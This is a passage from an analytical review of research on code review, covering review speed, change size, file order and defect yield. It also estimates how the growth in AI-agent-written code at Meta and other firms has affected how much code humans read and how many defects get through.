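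The researchers also tested each person's working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. People with greater capacity tended to find more of the defects that involve several distant pieces of code. For other defects, working memory made almost no difference. This suggests that a larger change could make defects harder to find even when the reviewer isn't hurrying, because she has more to remember and may forget one part of a defect before she reaches another. The comparison between the small and large changes is imperfect because they contained different code and different defects, and the small one may have been easier.

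*First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, varied only the order of the files in a code change. The researchers wrote a five-file Java change and planted two unrelated functional defects in it. They avoided links between non-adjacent files so that participants would have little reason to read out of order. They expected file order to have a stronger effect in a longer change, but feared that more participants would quit before the end.

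*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a defect when it was in the first file than when it was in the last. They also spent much less time on the later files. The same defects were easier to find in one position than in another, so differences in the code cannot explain this result. Reviewers of a five-file change evidently read some files less carefully than others, probably giving them both less time and less concentration.

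Baum and colleagues also tested whether the order in which reviewers see the code affects the number of defects they find per hour, and could not reliably conclude that it does. The two experiments are compatible. If a reviewer has limited attention, moving a file to the top helps her find the defects in that file but makes her more likely to miss defects in the files that move down.

Reviewers may not read a large change from beginning to end. Dürschmid's chapter describes research by Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) in which reviewers mostly read straight through only when a change had fewer than 175 lines. With larger changes, some approved the easy parts first, and others looked for the central edit and worked outwards. They divided very large changes into parts, for example by reading one commit (a saved set of edits) at a time. A reviewer who goes through such a change at 800 lines an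 hour may therefore be reading 200 lines carefully and glancing at the rest.

### Files, directories and missed bugs

Rahman and colleagues looked for the effects of file order and change size in 330,343 pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. They had no list of missed defects, so they assumed that a review had missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to alter that file included a bug fix to it. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "fail" in the developers' descriptions.

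By this rule, reviewers missed a bug in 57% of the 756,814 file records. That estimate is surely too high, because the later fix may concern an older defect. The researchers don't claim that the rule is correct for every file.

The figure was 56.7% for files in first position and 61.5% for files in position 30. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is tiny. Files with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. The comparison also mixes position with pull request size, since only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file in position 30. Because GitHub lists files alphabetically by path, position also partly reflects the kind of file.

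The results for size contradict the usual advice to keep changes small. Over 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files had a later bug fix, about the same as in those with more than 20. The lowest figure was 35.1%, for pull requests with exactly ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of very small changes may see too little of the surrounding code to judge them. Another possible explanation is that many small changes repair bug-prone files, which soon need another repair regardless of how good the review was. The sharp drop at ten files is suspicious and might come from the habits of a few projects. The study gives reason to doubt that small changes are always safer, but its evidence is too indirect to show that they are riskier.

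Its clearest result is that each additional file in a change reduced the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. If 30% of the files in a two-file change received comments, about 15% would in a 12-file change. The larger change would still have more files with comments, nearly two on average instead of 0.6, but many more without any. As with defects at Cisco, reviewers do more in total on a larger change but less for each part of it.

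How widely a change is spread may matter as much as how long it is. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) is a case-control study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change touched more directories. This design can't give the yield, because the researchers choose how many reviews of each kind to include. But every review had a defect to find, which avoids the main problem with found-defect density. The result also fits Mark's preference for one logical alteration per change, since an edit with a single purpose will often stay in one part of the code.

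Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, found that reviewers at Mozilla had missed bugs in about 54% of the changes they reviewed. This figure includes any change with at least one missed bug, even if the reviewer found nine out of ten. It therefore doesn't mean that reviewers find less than half of all bugs, though it is sometimes read that way.

Counting the changes that still contain a bug after review also makes reviews of large changes look less effective, even when reviewers find the same share of bugs in large and small changes. Suppose reviewers have a 50% chance of finding each bug, whatever the size of the change. A small change with one bug then has a 50% chance of keeping at least one bug after review, and a large change with five bugs has a 97% chance.

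### Evidence against a strict limit

Evidence on whether weak review leads to more post-release defects is mixed. The original analysis of Qt and two other projects estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional post-release defects, and those with low review participation had up to five. When Krutauz and colleagues replicated the analysis, review measures did not improve predictions of post-release defects. Both studies compare whole components, so neither settles whether oversized changes let many more defects through.

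In a survey about making code review faster, the median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 source lines, twice Smart Bear's maximum of 400. The respondents strongly opposed abandoning review, so they presumably thought that someone could still review a change of that size properly. But their answers don't show how many defects they would find. At 200 lines an hour, an 800-line change takes four hours to read, more than the 3.2 hours that Google's developers spent on all their reviewing in an average week.

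## How much code agents submit, and what the older findings predict

A reviewer who reads 200 lines of code an hour and spends three hours a week on review can read about 600 lines a week. Whether that is enough depends on how much code her colleagues submit. At some companies, that amount has grown quickly since developers began using coding agents.

### Growth at Meta and in DX's data

Changes at Meta have become larger and more frequent. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of "significant lines" per human-landed change rose by 105.9% in a year. Landing is Meta's word for merging, so the figure presumably excludes changes merged automatically. Changes per developer per month rose by 51% over the same year, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of this increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed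 within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The researchers withhold the exact dates for confidentiality.

DX, a company that measures developer productivity, found a similar but smaller trend across more than 400 companies. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), it reports that the median pull request grew 64%, from 44 to 72 lines, between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 27.4% in the first. DX says pull requests grew because AI tends to write more lines than people do. That is plausible, but DX did not compare AI-written changes with human ones, and developers may also be using AI to attempt bigger tasks.

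The number of pull requests also grew. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* reports a median of 1.94 per engineer per week, up 37% from 1.42 four quarters earlier. Small organisations and technology companies accounted for most of the increase.

The typical change is still small. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 22 minutes for 72 lines, compared with 13 minutes for 44. Both sizes and Google's median of 24 lines are far below Smart Bear's limit of 200 to 400 lines, even if Google's median has since doubled. A developer who matches both of DX's medians submits about 140 lines a week, which a colleague could read carefully in 42 minutes.

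However, a median doesn't show how large the largest changes are. One 5,000-line change takes as much reading as 69 changes of median size, so a team with a modest median can still receive more code than it can read. For most changes, the problem is therefore the total number of lines rather than the size of any one change.

### Whether agents' changes are larger than people's

If agents write larger changes than people do, a team that uses them more should expect its average change to grow. Studies disagree on whether agents' changes are larger. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

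*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents tend to make smaller and more localised changes than people, although Claude Code and Codex vary more than the other agents. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found almost no difference in length, with a median of 90 lines for agents and 88 for people. They note that Watanabe and colleagues, who studied only Claude Code, found that agents introduce more code.

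The choice of agent explains much of this. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared merged agent and human changes to popular Python projects. For each agent, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen agent change has more lines than a randomly chosen human one, minus the probability that it has fewer. The table converts their results into the probability that the agent's change is larger, counting each tie as half.

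| Agent | Merged changes collected | Chance that the agent's change is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 166 | 64% |
| Devin | 512 | 63% |
| Cursor | 291 | 48% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5,451 | 45% |
| GitHub Copilot | 874 | 41% |
| All agents together | 7,293 | 49% |

Claude Code's changes tend to be larger than human-written ones, while Copilot's tend to be smaller. Codex accounts for three quarters of the merged changes that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected and 65% of the agent changes in Pham and Ghaleb's data, so a comparison that pools all agents mostly describes Codex unless the researchers correct for this.

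Measured size also depends on which changes a study includes. Pham and Ghaleb included rejected changes, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured size only in merged ones. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites two studies in which projects were less likely to merge an agent's change if it was large, so a sample of merged changes underrepresents large ones. The samples also cover different programming languages and set different thresholds for project popularity. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, attribute researchers' opposite results from AIDev to such choices of agents, repositories and thresholds.

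Some of the disagreement is only about the word "smaller". Pham and Ghaleb call agents' changes smaller because they touch a median of three files instead of four and one directory instead of two, although they contain as many lines. Being less spread out may make them slightly easier to review, since the Chromium OS study linked changes across many directories to missed security defects.

These findings are compatible with the growth at Meta and in DX's data. Pham and Ghaleb compared agents with people over roughly the same months, ending in mid-2025, while Meta and DX compared all changes with those of a year earlier. Changes that a developer writes with an AI assistant and submits herself may also be counted as human. If AI makes those changes longer too, the overall median could rise while the gap between the groups stays at zero. And even if each agent change is no larger than a human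 one, reviewers have more to read when the number of changes grows.

### What a threefold increase would do to review

Together, Meta's two increases amount to about 3.1 times as many lines per developer (2.059 × 1.51). Suppose a team used to submit 1,000 lines a week and read them in five hours, at 200 LOC an hour. With the same increase, it would submit about 3,100 lines and have to read about 620 LOC an hour to cover every line in the same five hours.

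It is reasonable to assume that review hours are fixed for most teams. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, slightly less than Google's developers already spent on average.

PSP students who read faster than 200 LOC an hour found 42% to 44% of their defects, and slower readers found 52% or 53%. Paulk's equation predicts that the team would lose 7 to 14 percentage points of yield by going from 200 to 620 LOC an hour, because it would spend 3.4 fewer hours reading each thousand lines and each hour adds 2 to 4 points. If reviewers instead find defects at a constant hourly rate, as Smart Bear reported from Cisco, yield would fall much further, by two thirds, because they would find the same number of defects each hour in three times as much code.

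The table applies both estimates to a team that used to find 50 of 100 defects, on the assumption that the new code has as many defects per line as the old.

| Situation | Defects present | Yield | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 3.1 times the code and 3.1 times the hours | 310 | 50% | 155 | 155 |
| Same hours, yield falls by 7 points | 310 | 43% | 134 | 176 |
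| Same hours, yield falls by 14 points | 310 | 36% | 113 | 197 |
| Same hours, constant number found per hour | 310 | 16% | 50 | 260 |

By Paulk's estimates, most of the extra missed defects come from the larger amount of code, not from faster reading. A team that tripled its review hours would still find 50% of the defects, but it would miss 155 instead of 50. To miss no more than before, it would have to find 84% of the defects.

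These figures are only an illustration and shouldn't be used as a forecast. Few teams may have read at 200 LOC an hour to begin with, and the Lucent reviewers probably read several times faster. The PSP students reviewed their own code before compiling it. Meta's two increases may cover different sets of changes, since the count per developer could include changes that no person had to read. The same calculation with DX's medians gives an increase of about 2.2 times and a speed of 450 LOC an hour, although the product of two medians is only a rough guide to the total.

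In an extreme case, the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used coding agents to port 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At 200 LOC an hour, reading that many lines would take about 2,700 hours. One person reviewing for 3.2 hours a week, the Google average, would need 16 years. To finish in 11 days, about 30 people would have had to read for eight hours a day, four times as long as Fagan allowed for an inspection session.

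The Rust version may have a different number of lines. A port is also easier than new code to check by means other than review, because the old version shows what the new one should do and developers can run both on the same inputs. But nobody could have reviewed the port at the recommended speed while the agents were writing it.

### Defects in AI-written code

The older studies measured code that people wrote, so their limits may not suit code from agents. Paulk found no sharp boundary at 200 LOC an hour even for human code, so there is no exact limit to apply to agents' code. A team can still ask whether AI-written code raises or lowers its safe review speed, the fastest at which it misses no more defects than it will accept.

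If agents write more defects per line, the safe review speed falls, even if each defect is as easy to spot as before. A team that accepts 10 missed defects per thousand lines must find 50% of the defects when the code contains 20 per thousand lines, and 75% when it contains 40.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no sign that agents' changes cause more bugs than people's once merged. They took 2,275 merged changes by agents and the same number by people, then searched the projects' later history for commits whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix". They used the SZZ algorithm to trace the lines each fix altered back to the commit that introduced them. In every quarter of the period in which a project used agents, a slightly smaller share of agents' changes than of people's contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter,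 and its size was negligible.

The result covers only the defects that got through review, so it does not show whether agents wrote more defects and reviewers caught the extra ones, or whether agents wrote fewer. The agents also worked most often on documentation, dependency updates and tests, which give them fewer chances to break the program. Keyword searches miss some fixes and count other edits as fixes, a weakness this study shares with Rahman and colleagues' work on file order. Still, the comparison does not support the view that agents' code is so much worse that reviewers must read it far more slowly.

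Pham and Ghaleb's findings are less favourable to agents. Later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. Half of the removals of agents' code came within three days, whereas the median for people's code was 34 days. Quick removal may mean that someone found a defect or that the agent had not finished the work.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such results depend on how long researchers track the code, whether they count commits or pull requests, and how they decide that an agent wrote something. Over the full period it covers, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. When Devin modified its own code, it usually did so soon after the merge, so its share of the changes is larger in a study with a short window. Early removals are therefore poor evidence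 of how many defects reviewers face.

The kinds of defect matter too, because some take longer to find. Published summaries of a study by Haider and Zimmermann differ on what reviewers find in agents' code. Farrag reports that functional correctness was the most common theme of review comments on agents' changes, while Agarwal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such reviews concentrate on style. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that agents make different mistakes from people.

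Reviewers may find it harder to notice code that the agent should not have written. Farrag cites research on one Python project in which agents often ignored existing code they could have reused. Every line in such a change can be correct, so the reviewer will see the problem only if she knows that a suitable function already exists or searches for one. Her speed in lines per hour does not include the extra files she reads.

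Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing items outside the change, to see how often reviewers point to code elsewhere in the project. At least 6.5% of the comments contained such a name, and the true share is probably higher because his method misses many references. These comments were more common in larger projects. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, and the evidence did not establish a clear difference between agents and people. Reviewers need time to consult the surrounding code whether an agent or a person wrote the change.

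Agents' code may also look more trustworthy than it is. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which people judged AI-written code by its readability, plausibility or passing tests instead of its correctness. An experienced reviewer may slow down at clumsy names and odd formatting, taking them as signs that the author was in a hurry. If an agent writes incorrect code as neatly as correct code, the reviewer loses that warning and has to check the logic everywhere. This would lower the safe reviewing speed, although nobody in these studies measured by how much.

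### Verbose and mechanical lines

Other traits of AI-written code should allow faster reading. One is verbosity, which DX blames for the growth in pull requests and which Agarwal and colleagues report from earlier research. Suppose a feature that used to take 100 lines now takes 200 and contains the same two defects. A reviewer who reads the longer version at 400 LOC an hour spends 30 minutes on it, the same time the shorter version would take at 200 LOC an hour. If the extra lines are easy to follow, she may find as large a share of the defects as before.

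The published figures don't show how much of the increase in change size at Meta is padding. If all of it is, the team in the earlier example has only 1.5 times as much real work to review, and reading at 620 LOC an hour is like reading the older, more compact code at about 300. If there is no padding, developers are submitting twice as much functionality in each change, and the full threefold increase applies.

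Padding still makes review harder. Reviewers can't tell that lines are redundant until they have read them, and repeated code can hide a small difference that matters. They also have more to keep in mind, which in Baum and colleagues' experiment seemed to matter most for defects that involve distant pieces of code. So verbosity raises the safe speed in lines per hour but probably increases the time needed to review each feature.

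Many changes also contain mechanical lines, such as a new name repeated in a hundred places. Meta's automatic reviewer treats some edits as safe, including changes to formatting and comments, the removal of unused code, and restructuring that doesn't change the program's behaviour. Adams and colleagues cite earlier work that put this kind of clean-up at more than 14% of Meta's changes. Agents also do a lot of other light work, such as documentation and tests. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, documentation made up 12% of agents' pull requests and tests 7%, and neither was among the four most common tasks for people.

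Mechanical lines make the reviewer's workload manageable only if there are enough of them. If she must read 620 lines in an hour and a third of them need only a glance, she still has to read about 410 properly, which is twice the recommended number.

Repetitive edits are harder to skip in review when an agent has produced them. A conventional program for renaming functions applies one fixed rule everywhere, so a developer can check the rule once and trust the result, but a language model may handle the hundredth case differently from the first. Meta's policy reflects this difference by allowing one approval to cover all the changes a fixed transformation generates, while requiring a separate check of each change from a language model.

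It is doubtful whether tests need less review than other code. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that sometimes merge changes without review did so for 69% of agents' test changes, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. A bad test can make broken code look correct, even though it does not break the program itself. Meta's automatic reviewer counts added tests as safe, but the company blocks automatic merging for its agent's pre-written tasks if their names include the word "test", to keep people in charge of test infrastructure. A reviewer who relies on an agent's tests to read the rest of its change faster should read the tests themselves carefully.

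### Changes that the submitter has not read

In all the older studies, someone had written the code by hand and so had at least thought about each line. PSP students then found around half of their remaining defects by reviewing their own work. A developer who asks an agent for a change can submit it without reading it, so the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

Suppose a change contains 20 defects. If the submitter reads it and finds half, 10 reach the reviewer, who misses five at a yield of 50%. If the submitter doesn't read it, all 20 reach her, and she misses 10 at the same yield. To miss only five, she would need a yield of 75%. Paulk's equation suggests that this would take her at least six more hours per thousand lines, which would mean slowing from 200 LOC an hour to 90 or less.

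It is not clear how often submitters skip this step. Agarwal and colleagues examined review discussions in 2,860 GitHub repositories. In the average project, the person who invoked the agent was the only human participant in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only participant in 21.5% of human pull requests. If the agent counts as the author, the person who invoked it was an independent reviewer, and agents' changes received more independent review than people's did. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work. Either way, if they did not read the change carefully, nobody did, and readers can't tell from the discussion thread whether they read it.

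Developers complain about unread changes. Farrag cites a study of forum discussions in which developers described low-quality AI contributions as shifting work from the contributor to the reviewer. Forum posts over-represent bad experiences, so they show that this happens but not how common it is.

A submitter who hasn't read the change also can't explain it, so the reviewer depends more on the agent's written description. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents describe individual commits better than people do but summarise whole pull requests slightly worse. The bigger problem is probably that nobody can tell the reviewer why the agent chose one approach over another, so she has to work it out from the code.

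Agents can make up for some of this by testing and correcting their code before they submit it. That removes defects a human author might have left for the reviewer, and may partly explain why merged agent changes appear no more prone to bugs than human ones. Testing helps less when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the agent may then write tests that confirm the misunderstanding, much as PSP students could repeat in review the mistaken assumption that caused the defect.

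## What has happened to human review as AI-written changes multiplied

A team that receives three times as much code can read faster, spend more hours reading, or leave some of it without human review. The older studies are mainly about the effects of reading faster. Some companies that have adopted coding agents have spent more time on review, and at least one has let many changes through without human review.

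### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged per month. Engineers had unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used the tools and when. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written, up from almost none at the start of the data.

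Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could use a *staggered difference-in-differences* design. They compared how much each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how much output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 changes a month to 26 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.3 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is the ratio of the two, an increase of about 18%.

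In its stricter form, the basic equation is:

log(changes per month) = developer's baseline + calendar-month effect + β × AI use

AI use is 1 in months when the developer used the tools and 0 otherwise. The baseline accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the calendar-month effect accounts for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a new model or the goal. The estimate of β is valid only if adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues without AI. Adopters' flat output before they started using AI supports this assumption. But if a developer decided to try AI and to work harder in the same month, the estimate would also include the effect of working harder.

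Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the study's main estimate, AI use at the level developers had reached by then increased output by about 46%. Methods that treated adoption as a single step gave estimates of 14% to 42%, and the results from the two that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI could have been due to chance. Reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whatever their cause.

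Most of these changes were small. The median size rose from 35 lines to 61, still far below 200. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the goal and 12,505 in April 2026, 2.4 times as many. The number of changes per developer doubled over the same period, while the average size of a change grew only from about 250 lines to 290. The extra work for reviewers therefore came mainly from the increase in the number of changes.

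Larger changes still contained most of the code. Half of the changes in April 2026 had 61 lines or fewer, and together they held at most about a tenth of all the lines. On average, 14% of a developer's changes had at least 500 lines, up from 10%. A size limit of 200 or 400 lines would not affect most of this company's changes, but it could affect much of the code its reviewers have to read.

Changes with the AI label had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. The difference remained when the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month. The data come from one company, but they avoid some of the problems of comparing agents and people across different open-source projects.

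### Fewer comments and more silent approvals

The number of changes across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed near 50%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

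The table converts these percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100 changes and 10 reviewers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes with only a silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| Changes with no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Commented changes per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5 | 9.7 |

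The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. One explanation is that people have a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review, so almost all the additional changes got either a quick approval or no review from a second person.

However, a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. A human may read a change carefully and have nothing to add because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems and the author has fixed them. The researchers didn't measure reading time, so their data can't show whether silent approvals became quicker. The study estimates AI's effect on output, but it had no comparison group for the review trends, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall in review coverage.

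Part of the fall was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Long waits may have been the reason. Before the growth in AI use, one in ten changes with a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more changes skipped the slow review queue, not because the company found a way to review each change faster.

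Reviewers seem to have reviewed AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. Comparing changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, a change with the AI label was about as likely to receive a human review as one without it. It also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after its first human review, with no more rounds of revision. The decline in review therefore affected the company's changes generally, including those that people still wrote themselves.

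### Why reverts did not increase

He and colleagues found no clear sign that developers later had to undo or repair a larger share of merged changes, as would be expected if weaker review had let more defects through. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly across the company. Using a model, they estimated that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was making 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many changes overall.

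The researchers also checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of merging a change with the AI label, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one without the label. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so authors were busier overall after merging AI-written changes. After accounting for this extra activity, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

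This check could easily miss a decline in the quality of review. It compares AI-written changes with other changes from the same month, which went through the same weakened review. If reviewers missed more defects in both, the difference might stay the same. The check also leaves out fixes by colleagues and fixes after the second week. Even after merging a change without the AI label, authors often opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to that change.

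The study also found that changes with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure doesn't measure how often developers had to undo AI's changes.

Bug fixes per developer, however, grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The researchers had no bug-tracking records, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to recognise, but this did not explain the whole difference. If an agent can repair a faulty change in minutes, a developer has less reason to undo it, so new defects might lead to more fixes without more reverts.

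There are at least four possible explanations for the flat revert rate, and more than one may be true.

**Reverts miss many defects.** Developers usually undo a change when it breaks something soon and obviously. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and developers are unlikely to revert working code just because it is hard to understand. Records that trace outages and bug reports to the change responsible would catch more of these defects, especially over a longer period. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

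**Automated review made up for the lost human coverage.** By the end, the AI reviewer covered 84% of changes, a larger share than human reviewers had ever stopped covering. It may have found the defects that people no longer looked for. The number of its comments that led authors to fix a functional defect would be better evidence of this than its total number of comments, many of which could be about style.

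**The AI-written changes may have been safer.** Developers may have given agents easier tasks, or the agents may have tested their work more thoroughly. Features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance work, which fits poorly with the idea that agents got easier tasks. Experts could test whether the AI-written changes were safer by examining a random sample of changes before review, without knowing which ones AI had written.

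**Human reviewers caught few functional defects before AI-written changes multiplied.** Mäntylä and Lassenius's findings and the Google survey both suggest that human review mainly improves names, structure and explanations. If so, a company could halve its human review without seeing many more failures.

The last explanation could greatly affect how many defects reviewers find. Suppose that reviewers find functional defects only in reviews with comments, that they find as many in each such review as before, and that the number of defects per change is constant. When the share of changes with such a review falls from 39% to 21%, reviewers find 46% fewer defects per change. The effect on the number missed depends on what share of defects they found originally.

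| Yield before | Yield after | Increase in missed defects per change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 46% |
| 20% | 11% | 12% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

If human reviewers used to find half of the functional defects and nothing had replaced them, failures at the company should have increased a lot. A flat revert rate is some evidence against that combination. But if reviewers used to find only a tenth of the defects, the increase would be too small to notice among the other influences on reverts. The same would be true if most of the changes reviewers stopped commenting on had few defects anyway.

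A company could distinguish between the explanations by randomly assigning each change to a human reviewer, an AI reviewer, both or neither, then having experts search a sample of the code for defects before releasing it. If AI review has filled the gap, code that only the AI reviewed should have about as few defects as code that both reviewed, and fewer than code that neither reviewed. If human review catches few functional defects, a human reviewer should make little difference even without an AI reviewer. If the changes are safer to begin with, the experts should find few defects even in code that nobody reviewed. And if reverts are a poor measure, the experts may find large differences between groups with similar revert rates.

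Until someone does this, the flat revert rate is good evidence that the company avoided a sudden collapse in quality, but not that reviewers' yield held up, because the researchers did not know how many defects the changes contained before or after review.

### Firms that spent more time on review

The company in He and colleagues' study may be unusual, since it gave developers a public target and unlimited access to AI tools. Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton, studied hundreds of firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Like He and colleagues, they used differences in adoption dates, but they compared whole firms before and after their developers began using agents.

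The paper has been revised as more data arrived, so published summaries give different figures. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software companies and supplied the data, described a preliminary version covering 100,000 engineers. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and UA.News's *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reported on a version with data up to March 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the version dated 14 November, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

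| After a firm adopts coding agents | Data to March 2026 (Infobae, UA.News) | Data to August 2026 (Woodruff) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to merge (March) or approval (August) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed work | No significant change | +13.7% resolved issues, borderline |

TechRadar reports a 49% increase in comments in the summary of *AI agents are great at writing new code*, but a 49% increase in review time in the article itself. It also reports that average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, which is a 49% increase, so the figure must refer to time.

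In both versions, code increased more than finished work, and reviews took longer. In the version with data up to March, the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction also nearly doubled. After reading the November version, Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made a few days earlier, that most teams would respond to AI by approving changes without reading them properly. He concluded that the typical firm was putting more effort into reading changes.

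The labour estimates support him. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 43.4% more labour on review and 22.7% less on coding. Lines of code grew by 44%, so review labour per line hardly changed. If these estimates are right, reviewers at the average firm did not have to read faster, and the older studies give no reason to expect their yield to fall.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, although 44% more code would mean 44% more missed defects if defects per line and the share caught in review stayed the same. Much of the extra code may have been padding, since completed work grew far less than the number of lines. Bug reports also depend on what users notice and bother to report, and the study had no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which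 the company required a senior engineer to approve such code.

The increase in comments is weaker evidence of careful human review than it seems, because AI tools write some of them. UA.News reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments in March 2026. If the 38.6% increase includes AI comments, and there were almost none before, people may have written only about 6% more comments per change. Elapsed time is also ambiguous, since it includes hours when nobody is reading.

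The contrast with He and colleagues' company probably reflects the size of the increase as well as policy. The number of changes there rose 3.1-fold, while at the average firm in Chen and Stratton's study it rose by about a third. A firm can meet an increase of a third by moving some people from coding to review. Tripling the time spent on review is harder, partly because suitable reviewers are scarce. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a firm can't quickly hire more people who know its code. Jellyfish's customers may also make its data look better than data from the industry as a whole would. Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

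In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that AI increased coding activity much more than software releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low enough that extra AI work can do little to make up for a shortage of human work. This is consistent with a bottleneck in review, but design, testing and deployment also need people and could slow releases just as much.

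Data from Faros AI, a vendor, seem to contradict the flat quality measures in the other studies. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's 2025 figures for more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, their average change was 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and bug counts rose by 9%. Whether quality declined depends on whether it is measured by total bugs or bugs per change. If the figures describe the same teams and the bug count is a total, bugs per change fell by about 45%, though users would still have met 9% more bugs. He and colleagues' revert rate has the same ambiguity, since a constant share of a much larger number of changes means many more reverts.

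### Comments per line and unrecorded reviews

Open-source projects have public review records, though these usually show only what people wrote or clicked. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell. The rate was much lower still for changes from automated accounts that submit agents' work.

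Comments per thousand lines can fall simply because changes get larger, as found-defect density did in the Cisco data. A reviewer who always leaves two comments per change would average 57 comments per thousand lines on 35-line changes and 33 on 61-line changes, a drop of 43%. Verbose code would have the same effect if the extra lines gave her nothing more to discuss. A fairer comparison would use changes of similar size and type over time.

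He and colleagues measured the share of changes with at least one human comment, which avoids this bias. Larger changes give reviewers more to comment on, so growth in size should, if anything, have raised the share, but it fell by nearly half. This is stronger evidence of less commenting than a fall in comments per line would be, although the figures come from only one company.

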